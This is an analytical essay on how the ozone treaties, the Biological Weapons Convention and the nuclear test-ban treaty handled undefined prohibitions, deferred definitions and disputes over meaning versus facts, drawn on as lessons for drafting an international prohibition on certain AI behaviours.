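A prohibition needs a workable meaning sooner than a goal does. A town council can resolve to reduce road deaths to a tolerable level and postpone setting the figure for years, because drivers do not need it to know how to drive. A ban on dangerous driving applies to every driver from the day it takes effect, so each of them needs some idea of what it covers. Domestic law can leave "dangerous" vague because courts interpret it as cases arise and drivers cannot refuse to appear. The climate convention has no equivalent. Very few parties have filed the declaration by which they can accept the International Court of Justice's jurisdiction over disputes under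 it. An AI red line would be a prohibition, so its parties would need a meaning, or an interim rule, far sooner than the parties to the climate convention did.

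## The ozone treaties: a general duty, then a list of chemicals

Governments agreed on a general duty to protect the ozone layer in the Vienna Convention of 22 March 1985. Less than thirty months later, in the Montreal Protocol of 16 September 1987, they listed eight ozone-destroying chemicals and limited how much of them countries could make and use. Negotiators agreed on these limits without working out how much damage to the ozone layer is too much, the kind of question that occupied the climate talks for eighteen years.

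The ozone layer absorbs much of the sun's ultraviolet radiation, which can cause skin cancer and harm crops. The UN Environment Programme (UNEP, 2018) dates the first warnings to the mid-1970s. Chemists had found that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), gases then common in refrigerators, aerosol sprays and foams, could carry chlorine up to the ozone layer and destroy it. The limits came more than a decade after those warnings, and a UNEP working group had been negotiating since 1982, so the ozone talks look less quick when counted from either date.

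### What the Vienna Convention left open

Article 2 of the *1985 Vienna Convention for the Protection of the Ozone Layer* (Centre for International Law edition) obliges the parties to take "appropriate measures" against "adverse effects" from human activities that modify the ozone layer or are likely to. The convention defines adverse effects as changes with "significant deleterious effects" on human health, ecosystems or useful materials, a formula close to the one in the climate convention seven years later. It does not specify how large an effect must be to count as significant, and it does not define "appropriate". Parties must also restrict activities "should it be found" that these have adverse effects, but the convention does not state who makes the finding.

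CFCs appear in an annex, but only in a list of substances for the parties to study, which also includes methane, hydrogen and water. A government could plausibly claim to comply by funding research and sharing data while its factories made more CFCs every year.

The gap resulted from an unfinished negotiation. The United States, Canada and the Nordic countries wanted to ban CFCs in aerosol sprays, as several of them had largely done at home. The European Community preferred a cap on production capacity, which would have left its own producers room to grow. A resolution in UNEP's *Vienna Convention for the Protection of the Ozone Layer Final Act* (1985) records that the working group had not completed a protocol on CFCs. It asked UNEP to resume the talks and authorised a conference to adopt a protocol, "if possible in 1987". This was deferred specification with a target date, although the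 instruction is in a resolution, not the treaty.

As an interim rule, the same resolution urged states to control their CFC emissions "to the maximum extent practicable" until a protocol took effect. States were not obliged to follow it, and Japan declared at once that each country should decide for itself how to control its emissions. Sixteen delegations also regretted that the convention gave no party the right to take a dispute to a third party for a binding ruling. In practice, only further negotiation could settle which measures were "appropriate".

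### Eight chemicals and a timetable

Two months before the Montreal conference, negotiators still disagreed about which chemicals to cover. UNEP's *Seventh Revised Draft Protocol* (1987) puts square brackets around unsettled wording, including the part of the title that would extend the treaty beyond CFCs. It notes that negotiators had not settled whether or how to include halons, bromine-based chemicals used in fire extinguishers. It also notes that UNEP's executive director inserted every figure in the article on cuts after informal consultations in Brussels. The size of the cuts thus came from bargaining, as Kyoto's 5 per cent did ten years later, rather than from a calculation of how much ozone people need.

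The final text, in "The World and Japan" Database's copy of the *Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer* (1987), defines a controlled substance as one "listed in Annex A". The annex, which the British government printed in FCDO (1990), names five CFCs and three halons by chemical formula. Each has an ozone-depleting potential, an estimate of the damage one tonne does compared with one tonne of CFC-11. To find its "calculated level" of production, a country multiplies the tonnes of each chemical by that chemical's potential and adds up the results within each group:

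calculated level = sum of (tonnes × ozone-depleting potential)

For example, a country that makes 100 tonnes of CFC-11, with a potential of 1.0, and 100 tonnes of CFC-115, with a potential of 0.6, has a calculated level of 160. It may choose which of the two to cut. The same limits apply to consumption, which the protocol defines as production plus imports minus exports.

Countries had to freeze CFCs at their 1986 level from mid-1989, cut them by 20 per cent from mid-1993, and halve them from mid-1998. They had to freeze halons from 1992, but not cut them. Developing countries that used less than 0.3 kilograms per person could delay all these steps by ten years.

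The protocol sets no target for the ozone layer itself, an omission Austria later tried to avoid in the climate convention. The protocol's preamble names the elimination of the chemicals as the "ultimate objective". Governments therefore did not need to define harm, because a target of zero does not depend on how much ozone loss each would tolerate.

### The adjustment procedure

Halving CFC use was not enough to stop chlorine from building up in the atmosphere, so the parties needed a way to tighten the schedule. Article 2(9) allows them to do this without a new treaty. The procedure has four steps:

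1. Expert panels review the science, the technology and the economics, and the parties use the results to assess the controls at least every four years.
2. The secretariat sends any proposed adjustment to all parties at least six months before the meeting that will consider it.
3. The parties try to reach consensus. If they fail, they may vote as a last resort.
4. The decision binds every party, normally six months after the UN Secretary-General, who keeps the treaty, circulates it.

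A state that votes against an adjustment is still bound by it. Unlike a member of the whaling convention, it cannot file an objection. It can leave the protocol, but only after four years as a party and with a year's notice, so it may have to comply in the meantime. The July draft had been unclear on this point, and its lawyers remarked that they could not tell whether changes adopted by majority would bind everyone or only the states that agreed. The Montreal conference settled the question by writing "binding on all Parties", when it could have kept the ambiguity and let each government read the text as it liked. Japan, which two years earlier had wanted each country to decide for itself, signed on the first day.

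States accepted this partly because the voting rule protected the largest consumers. In 1987 an adjustment needed the votes of two thirds of the parties voting, and those in favour had to account for at least half of the parties' total consumption of the controlled chemicals. Industrialised countries used most of the chemicals, so they could block any change. An amendment adopted in London in 1990, which UNEP reproduces, kept the two-thirds requirement but replaced the consumption test with two separate majorities, one among the developing countries covered by the ten-year delay and one among all other parties. If 100 developing countries and 50 others voted, the developing countries could reach two thirds by themselves but would still need 26 of the others.

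The procedure covers only chemicals that are already on the list. Adding one requires an amendment.

| Type of change | Vote needed if there is no consensus | Whom it binds |
|---|---|---|
| Adjustment: faster or deeper cuts in a listed chemical, or a revised ozone-depleting potential | Two thirds, with a majority in each of the two groups | Every party |
| New or revised annex on a scientific, technical or administrative matter | Two thirds | Every party that does not object within six months |
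| Amendment: a new chemical and the controls on it | Two thirds | The parties that ratify it |

The parties first used the adjustment procedure in London, where they agreed to end CFC production by 2000. They adopted the changes on 29 June 1990, and these took effect on 7 March 1991, according to the Marine Mammal Commission's *Adjustments to the Montreal Protocol on Substances That Deplete the Ozone Layer* (1990). In Copenhagen in November 1992, they brought the CFC deadline forward to 1996 and set a 1994 deadline for halons. According to the United Nations' *Montreal Protocol Handbook*, the Copenhagen adjustments became binding on all parties on 22 September 1993. The amendment adopted at the same meeting needed twenty ratifications to take effect.

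The parties have adopted every adjustment so far by consensus, so no state has had to obey one that it formally voted against. The possibility of a vote may still have mattered, since a government that expects to lose has less reason to hold out, but nobody can measure that effect from a record without votes.

Amendments have been much slower when governments disagreed. Hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs), which replaced CFCs in many uses, do almost no harm to ozone but strongly warm the climate. The United States, Canada and Mexico proposed adding them to the protocol. JRECO, a Japanese refrigerants organisation, reports that India, Saudi Arabia and Kuwait were still resisting in 2013, partly because HFCs do not deplete ozone. The parties agreed on an amendment only in 2016, about seven years after the first proposals. States can thus extend a list beyond its original purpose, but only if the states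 concerned consent.

### Who decides what is "essential"

Article 2A, in a later consolidated text of the *Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer*, bans the production and consumption of CFCs from 1996, except for what is needed for uses that the parties agree "to be essential". The protocol does not define "essential", but the parties set criteria for it at the Copenhagen meeting, before either the halon ban or the CFC ban took effect.

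Under UNEP's *Decision IV/25*, a use qualifies as "essential" only if it is necessary for health or safety, or critical for the functioning of society, and if no technically and economically feasible alternative is acceptable for health and the environment. The parties should allow new production for such a use only if the applicant has taken all economically feasible steps to reduce the use and its emissions, and cannot get enough of the chemical from existing or recycled stocks. "Critical for the functioning of society" is hardly clearer than "essential". The test of alternatives does more to settle which uses qualify, because experts can investigate whether a substitute exists.

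China and Russia went through this process in 2012 to obtain CFCs for metered-dose inhalers, the pocket sprays used for asthma. Developing countries had to end CFC production by 2010, so China, like Russia, now needed an exemption. Applications start at the national level. In the United States, for example, companies apply to the environmental regulator by 30 September each year, according to EPA's *Protection of Stratospheric Ozone* (2014), and the government then decides what to nominate. Decision IV/25 requires governments to send nominations for CFCs to the secretariat at least nine months before the parties meet. A technical panel and its specialist committee, in this case on medical uses, then assess the quantity, the stocks and the alternatives, and report at least three months before the meeting.

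A working group of the parties considered the nominations for 2013 in Bangkok in July 2012. UNEP's *Draft decision on essential-use nominations for controlled substances for 2013* (2012) shows that the two applicants, China and Russia, wrote the text under discussion. The draft repeated the rule that inhalers do not qualify where feasible alternatives exist. In November the full meeting authorised 388.82 tonnes of CFCs for China and 212 tonnes for Russia. China had also wanted CFCs for traditional medicine in remote areas. In the final decision, published by UNEP, the parties told China to provide more evidence about the lack of alternatives there if it asked again.

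A year later, according to UNEP, the parties allowed China 235.05 tonnes for 2014 and Russia another 212, although alternatives existed for some of the products. Russia was to stop applying after that. This was generous, but the quantities were tiny compared with the more than one million tonnes of CFCs the world used in 1986. The parties have also distinguished between similar products. The US drug regulator, the FDA, noted that they had granted no exemptions for steroid nasal sprays, which were also available as water-based solutions.

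The parties decide on exemptions after the experts advise them. Methyl bromide, a soil fumigant, has its own, similar procedure. In 2013 a committee recommended smaller exemptions for it than the United States, Canada and Australia had requested. JRECO reports that the three countries insisted on the full amounts and got them. An applicant with enough influence can therefore get more than the experts think the criteria allow.

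The exemption's most useful feature is that it reverses the permissive *Lotus* default. The ban on CFCs applies until the parties agree on an exception, so a state cannot gain access to CFCs by delaying the decision on what is essential.

### Why the ozone talks moved quickly

The CFC industry was small enough to regulate because a limited number of companies made the chemicals. The largest, the American firm DuPont, had about a quarter of the world market. The protocol could take effect once eleven states or organisations accounting for two thirds of world consumption had ratified it, so negotiators needed the support of the United States, the European Community, Japan and the Soviet Union far more than that of other countries.

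In 1987 industry had no substitutes ready for many uses, though substitutes are often given equal credit. The July draft would have exempted uses without a commercially available substitute from eventual elimination, but the final protocol does not contain that exception. Companies had reason to expect they could develop replacements once regulation created a market, and DuPont announced in 1988 that it would stop making CFCs. Substitutes therefore explain the acceleration of 1990 and 1992 better than they explain the original deal. Russia was still receiving exemptions for inhalers eighteen years after the general ban, which also suggests that countries could agree to a ban before every use had a substitute.

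Trade measures mainly affected which countries joined. Parties had to ban imports of the listed chemicals from non-parties within a year of the protocol's entry into force, and later had to ban imports of some products containing them. Non-parties that obeyed the limits were exempt from both bans. A country therefore could not profit much by staying outside the protocol and selling to its parties. But China and India joined only after the London meeting created a fund to pay developing countries' costs, which suggests that the threat to trade was not enough to persuade large countries with growing industries.

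The discovery of the ozone hole came too late to explain the Vienna convention. British scientists reported the severe seasonal loss of ozone over Antarctica in May 1985, two months after the conference. The discovery surely added urgency, but scientists had not yet established the hole's cause when governments met in Montreal, and the protocol describes its controls as "precautionary". By 1990 they had traced the hole to chlorine from CFCs and similar chemicals, so the discovery probably did more to tighten the protocol than to produce it.

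Treaty design explains how fast an agreement became law better than it explains why governments wanted cuts. The adjustment procedure spared them a round of ratifications each time the scientific findings became more alarming. The long dispute over HFCs suggests that the procedure could not have produced the agreement in London if the main producers had opposed it. The causes can't be weighed exactly from one successful case, but concentrated production and the prospect of substitutes were probably necessary, and the procedure then saved years.

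### What a formula makes easy

A laboratory can test whether a cylinder contains CFC-11, and the answer does not depend on who owns the cylinder or how they intend to use it. Governments can count the tonnes that leave a factory or cross a border. In 2013, according to UNEP, all 183 parties that had reported their data were in compliance. UNEP can make such a statement only because "controlled substance" means the same thing in every report.

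Even with a list of chemicals, the drafters had to decide what it covered. The July draft excluded mixtures containing less than a bracketed percentage of a listed chemical. The final text covers mixtures but excludes chemicals inside manufactured products, so it counts CFCs in a storage tank but not those in a finished refrigerator. Manufacturers also replaced many CFCs with hydrochlorofluorocarbons, related chemicals that were less damaging to ozone but not on the list, and the parties had to add these by amendment in 1992.

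These problems were manageable because chemists could identify each new substance as exactly as the old ones. An annex of prohibited AI behaviours would have no equivalent of a chemical formula, because the same action can be permitted or forbidden depending on its purpose, its target and who authorised it.

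## Biological weapons and nuclear tests: two bans with undefined terms

Germs raise the same difficulty as AI behaviours, because a vaccine laboratory and a weapons laboratory can grow the same strain of anthrax. A list of forbidden bacteria would either stop the vaccine work or miss the weapon. The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 therefore prohibits agents according to what people keep them for. The drafters of the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996 prohibited nuclear explosions without defining them, and relied on what the nuclear powers had said they understood the term to mean. Both treaties are prohibitions, so they are closer to an AI red line than the climate convention's objective is.

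### The purpose test

The biological convention opened for signature in April 1972 and took effect in March 1975, according to *Biological Weapons Convention*, a summary by the UN Office for Disarmament Affairs (UNODA). The convention supplements the 1925 Geneva Protocol, which prohibited only the use of such weapons. Under Article I, each party promises never to develop, produce, stockpile, acquire or retain biological agents or toxins whose kind or amount has "no justification for prophylactic, protective or other peaceful purposes". The same promise covers any weapon, delivery system or other equipment designed for using these germs and poisons in war or with another hostile aim.

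To apply the first part, an official asks what an agent is for, whether that purpose is peaceful, and whether it requires this agent in this amount. A few grams of anthrax spores for testing a vaccine would pass, but several tonnes would not, because no vaccine trial needs that much. Botulinum toxin is among the deadliest substances known, but doctors may inject it in minute doses. Negotiators understood "protective" to cover masks, filters and detectors, but not germs that a government stockpiles for retaliation. The ban on agents is therefore not absolute, as ICRC's *The Biological Weapons Convention* points out.

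"Biological agents" is a general term, so the parties do not have to update a list if someone assembles a new virus from scratch next year. Whether an agent has "no justification" is a vaguer question that must be judged case by case, and the convention does not specify who should judge it.

Switzerland noticed this early. When it joined, it reserved the right to decide for itself which equipment the ban covered, because hardly any equipment is useful only for germ warfare. According to the ICRC, the United States objected to a state making such decisions for itself. In the American view, the ban covered items whose design showed that they could be used only for germ warfare, or that they were intended to be capable of it. The ICRC comments that few items would meet this standard.

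### How review conferences extended the test

The parties meet about every five years to review the convention. At most of these conferences they have gone through it article by article and adopted a final declaration by consensus. The declarations from 1980 to 2016 appear under the heading "additional understandings" in VERTIC's *Background documents*, a collection by a London organisation that works on treaty verification. On Article I, the main steps were these:

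| Year | What the parties agreed |
|---|---|
| 1980 | Article I had proved comprehensive enough to cover recent scientific developments |
| 1986 | It covers natural and artificially created agents, and synthetic versions of toxins; it applies to genetic engineering |
| 1991 | Releasing pathogens in the open air as an experiment, without a peaceful justification, is inconsistent with it |
| 1996 | It applies to work that draws on genome studies; using biological weapons is effectively a violation |
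| 2006 | It applies to all developments in the life sciences and in other relevant sciences |

Besides covering new science, the 1996 understanding addressed use, which Article I does not mention. Many governments had joined the 1925 protocol while reserving a right to retaliate in kind. Iran proposed closing the gap with a formal amendment, which each state would have had to ratify. The conference instead declared that any use without a peaceful purpose is effectively a breach of Article I, reasoning that nobody can use a weapon without first possessing it. The declaration came twenty-four years after the convention was signed, but it needed no ratifications, and it carries weight in interpreting the treaty because the parties adopted it by consensus.

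This method's weakness is that a single government can stop it. The conference that began in 2001 ended without a declaration. *The Final Document of the Review Conference and some reflections* (CBW Events, 2023) reports that the president of the ninth conference announced on its last day, in December 2022, that he had dropped the article-by-article review for lack of consensus. The parties have therefore not restated the meaning of Article I since 2016. The earlier understandings still stand because no conference has withdrawn them, and failing to restate them does much less damage than having no definition would.

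The definition may not have been seriously tested. NTI's *The INTENT Framework* (2025), a paper from an American foundation that works on nuclear and biological risks, attributes the long lack of dispute over Article I partly to the absence of major technological disruption, and says that gene editing, gene drives and DNA synthesis have begun to change this. But the phrase "whatever their origin or method of production" already covers edited or synthesised organisms. With new techniques, it is probably harder to tell what an organism is for than whether the convention applies to it.

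### American bomblets and Soviet anthrax

In September 2001 the *New York Times* disclosed three secret American biodefence projects. The CIA had built and tested a copy of a Soviet bomblet, a small bomb for spreading germs. The Pentagon had assembled a germ factory in Nevada from equipment bought on the open market, to see whether terrorists could do the same, and had made only harmless microbes there. The Defense Intelligence Agency planned to make a strain of anthrax like one that Russian scientists had reported, to check whether the American vaccine worked against it.

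Under the purpose test, the anthrax plan looks lawful if the quantity stayed small, because testing a vaccine is a protective purpose and needs only a small sample. The factory also passes, at least for what it produced. The bomblet is harder to judge because the part of Article I on weapons and delivery has no express exception for protective work. Only the purpose the device was designed for matters there. Soviet designers had built the original to spread disease, and by the standard the United States had put to Switzerland, it is hard to see what other use the design could have had. American officials replied that the copy lacked a fuse and other parts, held no live agent, and served to measure a threat. Officials in the Clinton administration had disagreed about whether the convention allowed it.

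No review conference has resolved the point. The Bush administration maintained that all three projects were lawful, and other governments had no procedure for obtaining a ruling. The United States had also omitted the projects from the yearly biodefence declarations that the parties exchange, so other states could not have raised the question earlier.

The Soviet Union, one of the three governments entrusted with the official copies of the Biological Weapons Convention, set up Biopreparat within about two years of signing it. This nominally civilian organisation employed tens of thousands of people and prepared anthrax, plague and smallpox for use in weapons. In April 1979 anthrax spores escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed more than sixty people. Officials in Moscow blamed contaminated meat until President Boris Yeltsin acknowledged the military's responsibility in 1992.

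Soviet diplomats denied that the anthrax existed; they never argued that tonnes of it had a peaceful justification. A more exact definition would not have helped, because everyone agreed on what the rule prohibited and one government lied about what it was doing. But the purpose test did make the lie easier. A fermenter that grows anthrax can also grow a livestock vaccine, so visitors who saw only the equipment could not disprove the cover story.

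Russia made the reverse accusation in 2022, claiming that American-funded laboratories in Ukraine were developing weapons. The United States and Ukraine answered that the laboratories tracked disease. Russia called a formal meeting of the parties, which reached no agreed conclusion, then asked the UN Security Council for an investigation. Only China voted with Russia, and the United States, Britain and France voted against. The convention lets any party complain to the Council, but five governments have a veto there and can block any complaint against themselves.

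### The argument over lists and thresholds

The convention has no inspectors. From 1995 to 2001, the Ad Hoc Group tried to negotiate a protocol that would add them. Its mandate allowed it to consider "definitions of terms and objective criteria", such as lists of agents and threshold quantities, and this reopened the question the drafters had avoided in 1972.

Russia wanted definitions and thresholds, arguing that an inspector needs something to measure. An inspector who finds two kilograms of a dangerous culture at a plant can compare that amount with a limit, but with only the phrase "no justification" to apply, would have to argue the case with the plant's director. Western governments opposed putting thresholds into the definition of the ban because any amount below the line would start to look permitted, and a few grams of a living culture can multiply into enough for a weapon within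 days. A vaccine manufacturer might also need more than the limit. If the definition listed specific agents, any agent missing from the list would seem to be allowed.

The two sides were partly arguing about different uses of the same list. Using a list to define the ban narrows it, but if the list only decides which facilities a government must declare, the ban still covers everything not on it. The chairman's compromise text of 2001 used a list to decide declarations and left Article I unchanged. Before that, delegations had spent years on drafts full of square brackets. The BWC Ad Hoc Group attached a warning to its 1997 working text that the text implied no agreement on scope or content.

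The talks failed because the United States rejected the whole approach in July 2001, not because of definitions. It argued that inspections would not catch cheats and would expose biodefence work and commercial secrets. No later body has had a mandate to finish the protocol.

The present effort is more cautious. The *BWC Review Conference Dispatch* of the Arms Control Association, an American research and advocacy group, reports that the 2022 conference gave a new working group fifteen meeting days a year from 2023 to 2026 and told it to send recommendations to the next review conference, due by 2027. CBW Events lists the group's seven topics, which include compliance and verification, scientific developments, and national laws, but not defining the terms of Article I. After its sixth session, in August 2025, the group still had only a draft of its final report. The BWC Working Group's *Draft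 final report of the Working Group* (2025), dated 1 October, recalls the 2022 decisions to develop standing mechanisms, including one to support cooperation on the peaceful uses of biology. A companion mechanism for reviewing science could help with Article I, since the parties can extend the purpose test to new techniques only if they know about them.

### Why the test ban does not define an explosion

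Article I of the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty prohibits "any nuclear weapon test explosion or any other nuclear explosion". Most of the wording comes from the partial test ban of 1963, which banned tests in the air, in space and under water but not underground. Nobody needed a definition for the explosions of that era, because a bomb of 100 kilotons, equal to 100,000 tons of TNT, is a nuclear explosion on any reading.

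The difficulty lay at the other end of the scale. In a hydronuclear experiment, scientists use chemical explosives to compress a small amount of plutonium or uranium until a chain reaction begins, and design the device so that the reaction stops after releasing very little energy. Goldblat (1997) traces the dispute over these experiments directly to the missing definition. The five recognised nuclear powers began with quite different positions, which the Acronym Institute, a British disarmament group that followed the talks, and UNIDIR's *Unfinished Business*, a history from the UN's disarmament research institute, both describe:

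- The United States wanted a private agreement among the five to allow tests of up to 4 pounds (1.8 kg) of TNT equivalent. In 1995 the Pentagon pressed for 500 tons.
- Britain and France wanted an exception for safety tests in "exceptional circumstances".
- China, which feared that it lacked the technology for tiny tests, wanted to ban any weapon test that released nuclear energy. It also wanted to keep the right to peaceful nuclear explosions, for example in mining.
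- Russia wanted to list the environments in which the treaty would ban tests. UNIDIR notes that this aroused suspicion, because a reinforced building might not count as any of them.

In June 1995 India tried to settle the matter with a definition, proposing to ban any release of nuclear energy caused by assembling or compressing nuclear material, with chemical explosives or by other means. Australian, British and German diplomats derided the text, with some reason. It would have prohibited experiments that India itself wanted to conduct, in which lasers compress tiny fuel pellets, and according to UNIDIR it would have allowed the peaceful explosions that India said it opposed. India invited its critics to help improve the draft, but Western governments did not reply.

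The breakthrough came that August, largely because of public pressure. France had announced a new series of tests in the Pacific, and consumers in several countries boycotted French wine. In Washington, a panel of senior scientists found that explosions below a kiloton would do little to keep existing warheads safe. Two physicists at an American environmental group, Thomas Cochran and Christopher Paine, had already shown that tests of 100 to 200 tons could help to develop new designs. On 10 August France accepted a complete ban and endorsed a text that Australia had proposed in March. The next day President Bill Clinton committed the United States to "a true zero yield ban".

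Neither government changed the wording of the Australian text. Britain had accepted it in April but insisted that it must not stop the nuclear powers from keeping their weapons safe and reliable. UNIDIR reports that others took this as a reference to hydronuclear experiments. So the phrase "any other nuclear explosion" could be read to allow small tests in April, but by August it was read to exclude them. Clinton quoted the phrase in his speech, so the new reading was on the record, though not in the treaty.

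The United States had never wanted a definition. Its negotiators thought one unnecessary and probably troublesome, according to a State Department analysis that the Federation of American Scientists published as *ARTICLE I*. Rombach (2026), in *China's Secret Nuclear Tests*, a paper for the German policy institute SWP, adds that a minimum yield would have created a loophole. Both reasons are believable. India's draft showed how easily a technical definition could cover research that governments meant to continue, and a minimum yield would have encouraged tests just below it. But once France and the United States had both accepted zero yield, a sentence recording that would have done little harm, and the treaty's opponents have used its absence as an argument ever since.

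### What "zero yield" means

Rombach describes the American "zero yield" standard as a ban on any explosion, whatever its size, that produces a self-sustaining, supercritical chain reaction. The standard does not rule out every release of nuclear energy. When an atom splits, it releases neutrons that can split other atoms, and *k* is the average number of further splittings that each splitting directly causes. A reaction is subcritical and dies out if *k* is below 1, and is supercritical and grows if *k* is above 1.

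If *k* is 0.9, for example, a hundred splittings lead to 90 more, then 81, and the total approaches 100 / (1 − 0.9) = 1,000 before the reaction stops. The nuclear energy released is too small to feel. If *k* is 2, the number doubles at each step. Starting from a single atom, 57 doublings release about as much energy as the 4 pounds of TNT in the early American proposal, 70 release about as much as 16 tons, and 80 about as much as 16 kilotons, roughly the yield of the Hiroshima bomb. Any yield limit would be an arbitrary point in this sequence, whereas *k* = 1 separates reactions that die out from reactions that grow.

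The United States therefore continues to run subcritical experiments, in which explosives compress plutonium but *k* stays below 1. In its analysis, the State Department lists these among the activities the treaty permits, along with power reactors, laser fusion and "fast burst" reactors. The list shows that applying even the physical criterion takes ordinary judgement. In a fast burst reactor, *k* rises above 1 for an instant before heat shuts the reaction down. A laser fusion shot at the National Ignition Facility in California in December 2022 released as much energy as about three quarters of a kilogram of TNT, not far below the limit once proposed for hydronuclear experiments. The State Department classes neither as an explosion.

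### Whether the nuclear powers read the ban differently

Daryl Kimball said on 9 October 2026 that all five recognised nuclear powers understand the treaty to ban any test that produces a self-sustaining chain reaction (Arms Control Association, *The CTBT at 30*, 2026). Russian officials told their parliament much the same before it approved ratification in 2000, saying that hydronuclear tests would contradict the treaty.

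American critics have long doubted this. Several members of a congressional commission on nuclear strategy complained in 2009 that the treaty did not define a test, and that other governments might read it as allowing yields of hundreds of tons. A 2020 State Department report described zero yield as the standard of the United States, Britain and France, and left Russia and China off that list.

There is little evidence that Russia or China interprets the test ban as allowing small supercritical tests. Neither has publicly claimed a right to conduct them. Critics infer this interpretation from what they believe the two countries have done, but a government that secretly breaks a rule may understand what it prohibits. The Loop's *US accusations of Chinese nuclear testing reshape arms control*, a commentary from a European political science association, is probably right that the real loophole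 is in the terminology. A state can call something an "experiment" rather than a "test", and at very low yields outsiders cannot easily contradict it.

### The accusations against Russia and China

American accusations have become more definite over time. In August 2019 the State Department said that China had "probably carried out multiple nuclear weapon-related tests or experiments" the year before. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Accuses China of Nuclear Test, Preparations* points out that the department did not go as far as finding that China had broken the treaty. The phrase "tests or experiments" does not distinguish between the two, though legality depends on that distinction. The department's April 2025 report went further on Russia and alleged supercritical tests at some time after 1996. RBC's *Как США со ссылкой на Россию и КНР обосновали мощность ядерных тестов* (2026), a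 Russian news report, notes that the department repeats the charge every year without giving a date, a place or a method.

In October 2025 President Donald Trump called for American nuclear tests "on an equal basis" with other countries. President Vladimir Putin asked his ministries for proposals on possible preparations for Russian tests, but according to RBC, Russia had announced no decision by the following February.

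The most specific charge came on 6 February 2026, when Under Secretary of State Thomas DiNanno told the Conference on Disarmament in Geneva that China had carried out a nuclear test on 22 June 2020. He accused China of preparing tests with yields in the hundreds of tons, and of hiding explosions by "decoupling", or setting them off in a large cavity so less of the shock reaches the surrounding rock. Robert Floyd, who heads the organisation that runs the treaty's monitoring network, replied that the network had detected nothing that day with the characteristics of a nuclear test (Hansler and Atwood, 2026, *US accuses China of secret nuclear test*). This did not refute the charge, because the network can reliably detect only explosions of about 500 tons or more.

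Eleven days later another American official, Christopher Yeaw, said that a station in Kazakhstan had recorded a magnitude 2.75 tremor near China's old test site at Lop Nur. He considered it very unlikely to be anything except an explosion and said it was consistent with a supercritical test, according to Vesti.bg's *САЩ разкриват нови подробности за предполагаем таен китайски ядрен тест* (2026), a Bulgarian news report. New Paradigms Forum's *US Claims of Secret Nuclear Testing & Implications* records his estimate that the explosion was 10 tons if nuclear and fully in contact with hard rock, or 5 tons if conventional.

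*Allegations of a Chinese Nuclear Test* (2026), a comment from the Japanese research institute JIIA, quotes China's government calling the allegations "entirely without basis" and accusing Washington of inventing them. The Chinese embassy in Washington told CNN that China adheres to its testing moratorium.

Rombach takes the American case seriously. The station recorded two signals twelve seconds apart, which would fit an explosion followed by the collapse of a cavity. Decoupling can shrink the apparent size of an explosion by a factor of 20 to 40 or more, so an explosion that appears to be 10 tons could actually be 200 to 400. He argues that such a yield is too large for the chemical explosives in a permitted experiment. But the large yield follows only if China decoupled the explosion, and the seismic record does not establish that it did. Without decoupling, 5 tons of ordinary explosive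 would produce the same tremor. Rombach calls the evidence inconclusive, and analysts who studied satellite images of the site found nothing that confirmed or refuted the claim.

Better instruments might help in future cases. *U.S. Mimics "Decoupled" Nuclear Detonation By Blowing Up A Tunnel Conventionally* (Trevithick, 2026), an article on a defence news site, describes an American experiment that uses ordinary explosives to show what a muffled nuclear test looks like on a seismograph.

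China and the United States do not appear to be arguing about what "nuclear explosion" means. DiNanno claimed that China hid its tests because it knew they violated its commitments, which makes sense only if China reads the ban roughly as the United States does. The charge against Russia includes too little detail to tell whether Moscow is denying the facts or regards whatever it did as permitted.

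### Who could settle the meaning

At present no body has the authority to do it. The UN General Assembly adopted the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty in September 1996 by 158 votes to 3, after India had blocked consensus in the negotiating conference. By the autumn of 2026, 188 states had signed it. *Договор, не испытанный временем* (2026), an anniversary article in the Russian newspaper Kommersant, counted 179 that had ratified it. But the treaty takes effect only when 44 named states with nuclear facilities have all ratified it. Eight of them never have, and Russia revoked its ratification in 2023. Of the eight, India, Pakistan and North Korea have not signed, while China, Egypt, Iran, Israel and the United States have signed but not ratified. Kommersant reports that Moscow blames the United States for the deadlock.

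The treaty's institutions therefore do not exist yet. The U.S. Senate's *Comprehensive Nuclear Test-Ban Treaty* (1997), which prints the text President Clinton submitted, provides for a conference of all parties and an executive council of 51. The council could order an inspection by 30 votes, and inspectors would arrive within six days of the request. Either body could ask the International Court of Justice for an advisory opinion if the General Assembly agreed. Even then, Clinton told the Senate, each party would judge compliance for itself. For now, a commission runs the monitoring network, collects data and prepares for inspections, but it has no power to interpret Article I. The states that have ratified can hold conferences to encourage the others to do so, but those conferences cannot waive the requirement of 44 ratifications.

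There are still two ways to clarify what "explosion" means. The General Assembly could ask the Court for an opinion now, as it did on climate change, though the opinion would not bind the nuclear powers. Or the five could publish a joint statement of what they take the word to mean. They came close in 2016, when they jointly declared that a nuclear explosion would defeat the treaty's object and purpose, but they did not define the term.

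That declaration concerned the treaty's interim rule. Under Article 18 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, a state that has signed a treaty must not defeat its object and purpose while ratification is pending, unless it makes clear that it will not join. The nuclear powers have also announced moratoria on testing. Both commitments use the same undefined word as the treaty, so they are also unclear about very small tests. They have been effective against large ones. Since 1998 only North Korea has announced a nuclear test, compared with more than 2,000 nuclear explosions in the half-century before.

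The treaty does properly delegate one question, whether to permit peaceful nuclear explosions. China gave up its demand for them in return for a clause that lets the first review conference consider permitting them. The conference would have to agree by consensus, and the parties would then have to amend the treaty. Until that happens the ban applies, just as the ban on CFCs applied to a use until its parties agreed that the use was essential. The drafters could have handled very small tests the same way, but the nuclear powers would have had to admit in the text that the question was open.

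### Disputes over words and disputes over facts

The disputes under the two treaties fall into groups that need different remedies.

| Dispute | What governments disagreed about | What could have settled it |
|---|---|---|
| Soviet germ weapons, until 1992 | Facts | Inspections, defectors or a confession |
| American bomblet, 2001 | Meaning: whether a protective purpose excuses a copied weapon | An understanding at a review conference |
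| Hydronuclear experiments, until August 1995 | Meaning: whether a very small chain reaction is an explosion | A definition, or a shared reading among the nuclear powers |
| Lop Nur, 2020 | Facts | An inspection soon after the event |
| Russian tests since 1996 | Unclear | More detail from the United States, then an inspection |

The more serious accusations are mostly about what governments did rather than what the treaties' terms mean. Imprecise wording did not let the Soviet Union build its biological arsenal, which is somewhat reassuring for anyone who wants to agree on a prohibition before defining it exactly. What happens after agreement is less reassuring, because neither treaty has working inspections, and without them a government under suspicion can deny the facts and has no need to argue about what a term means.

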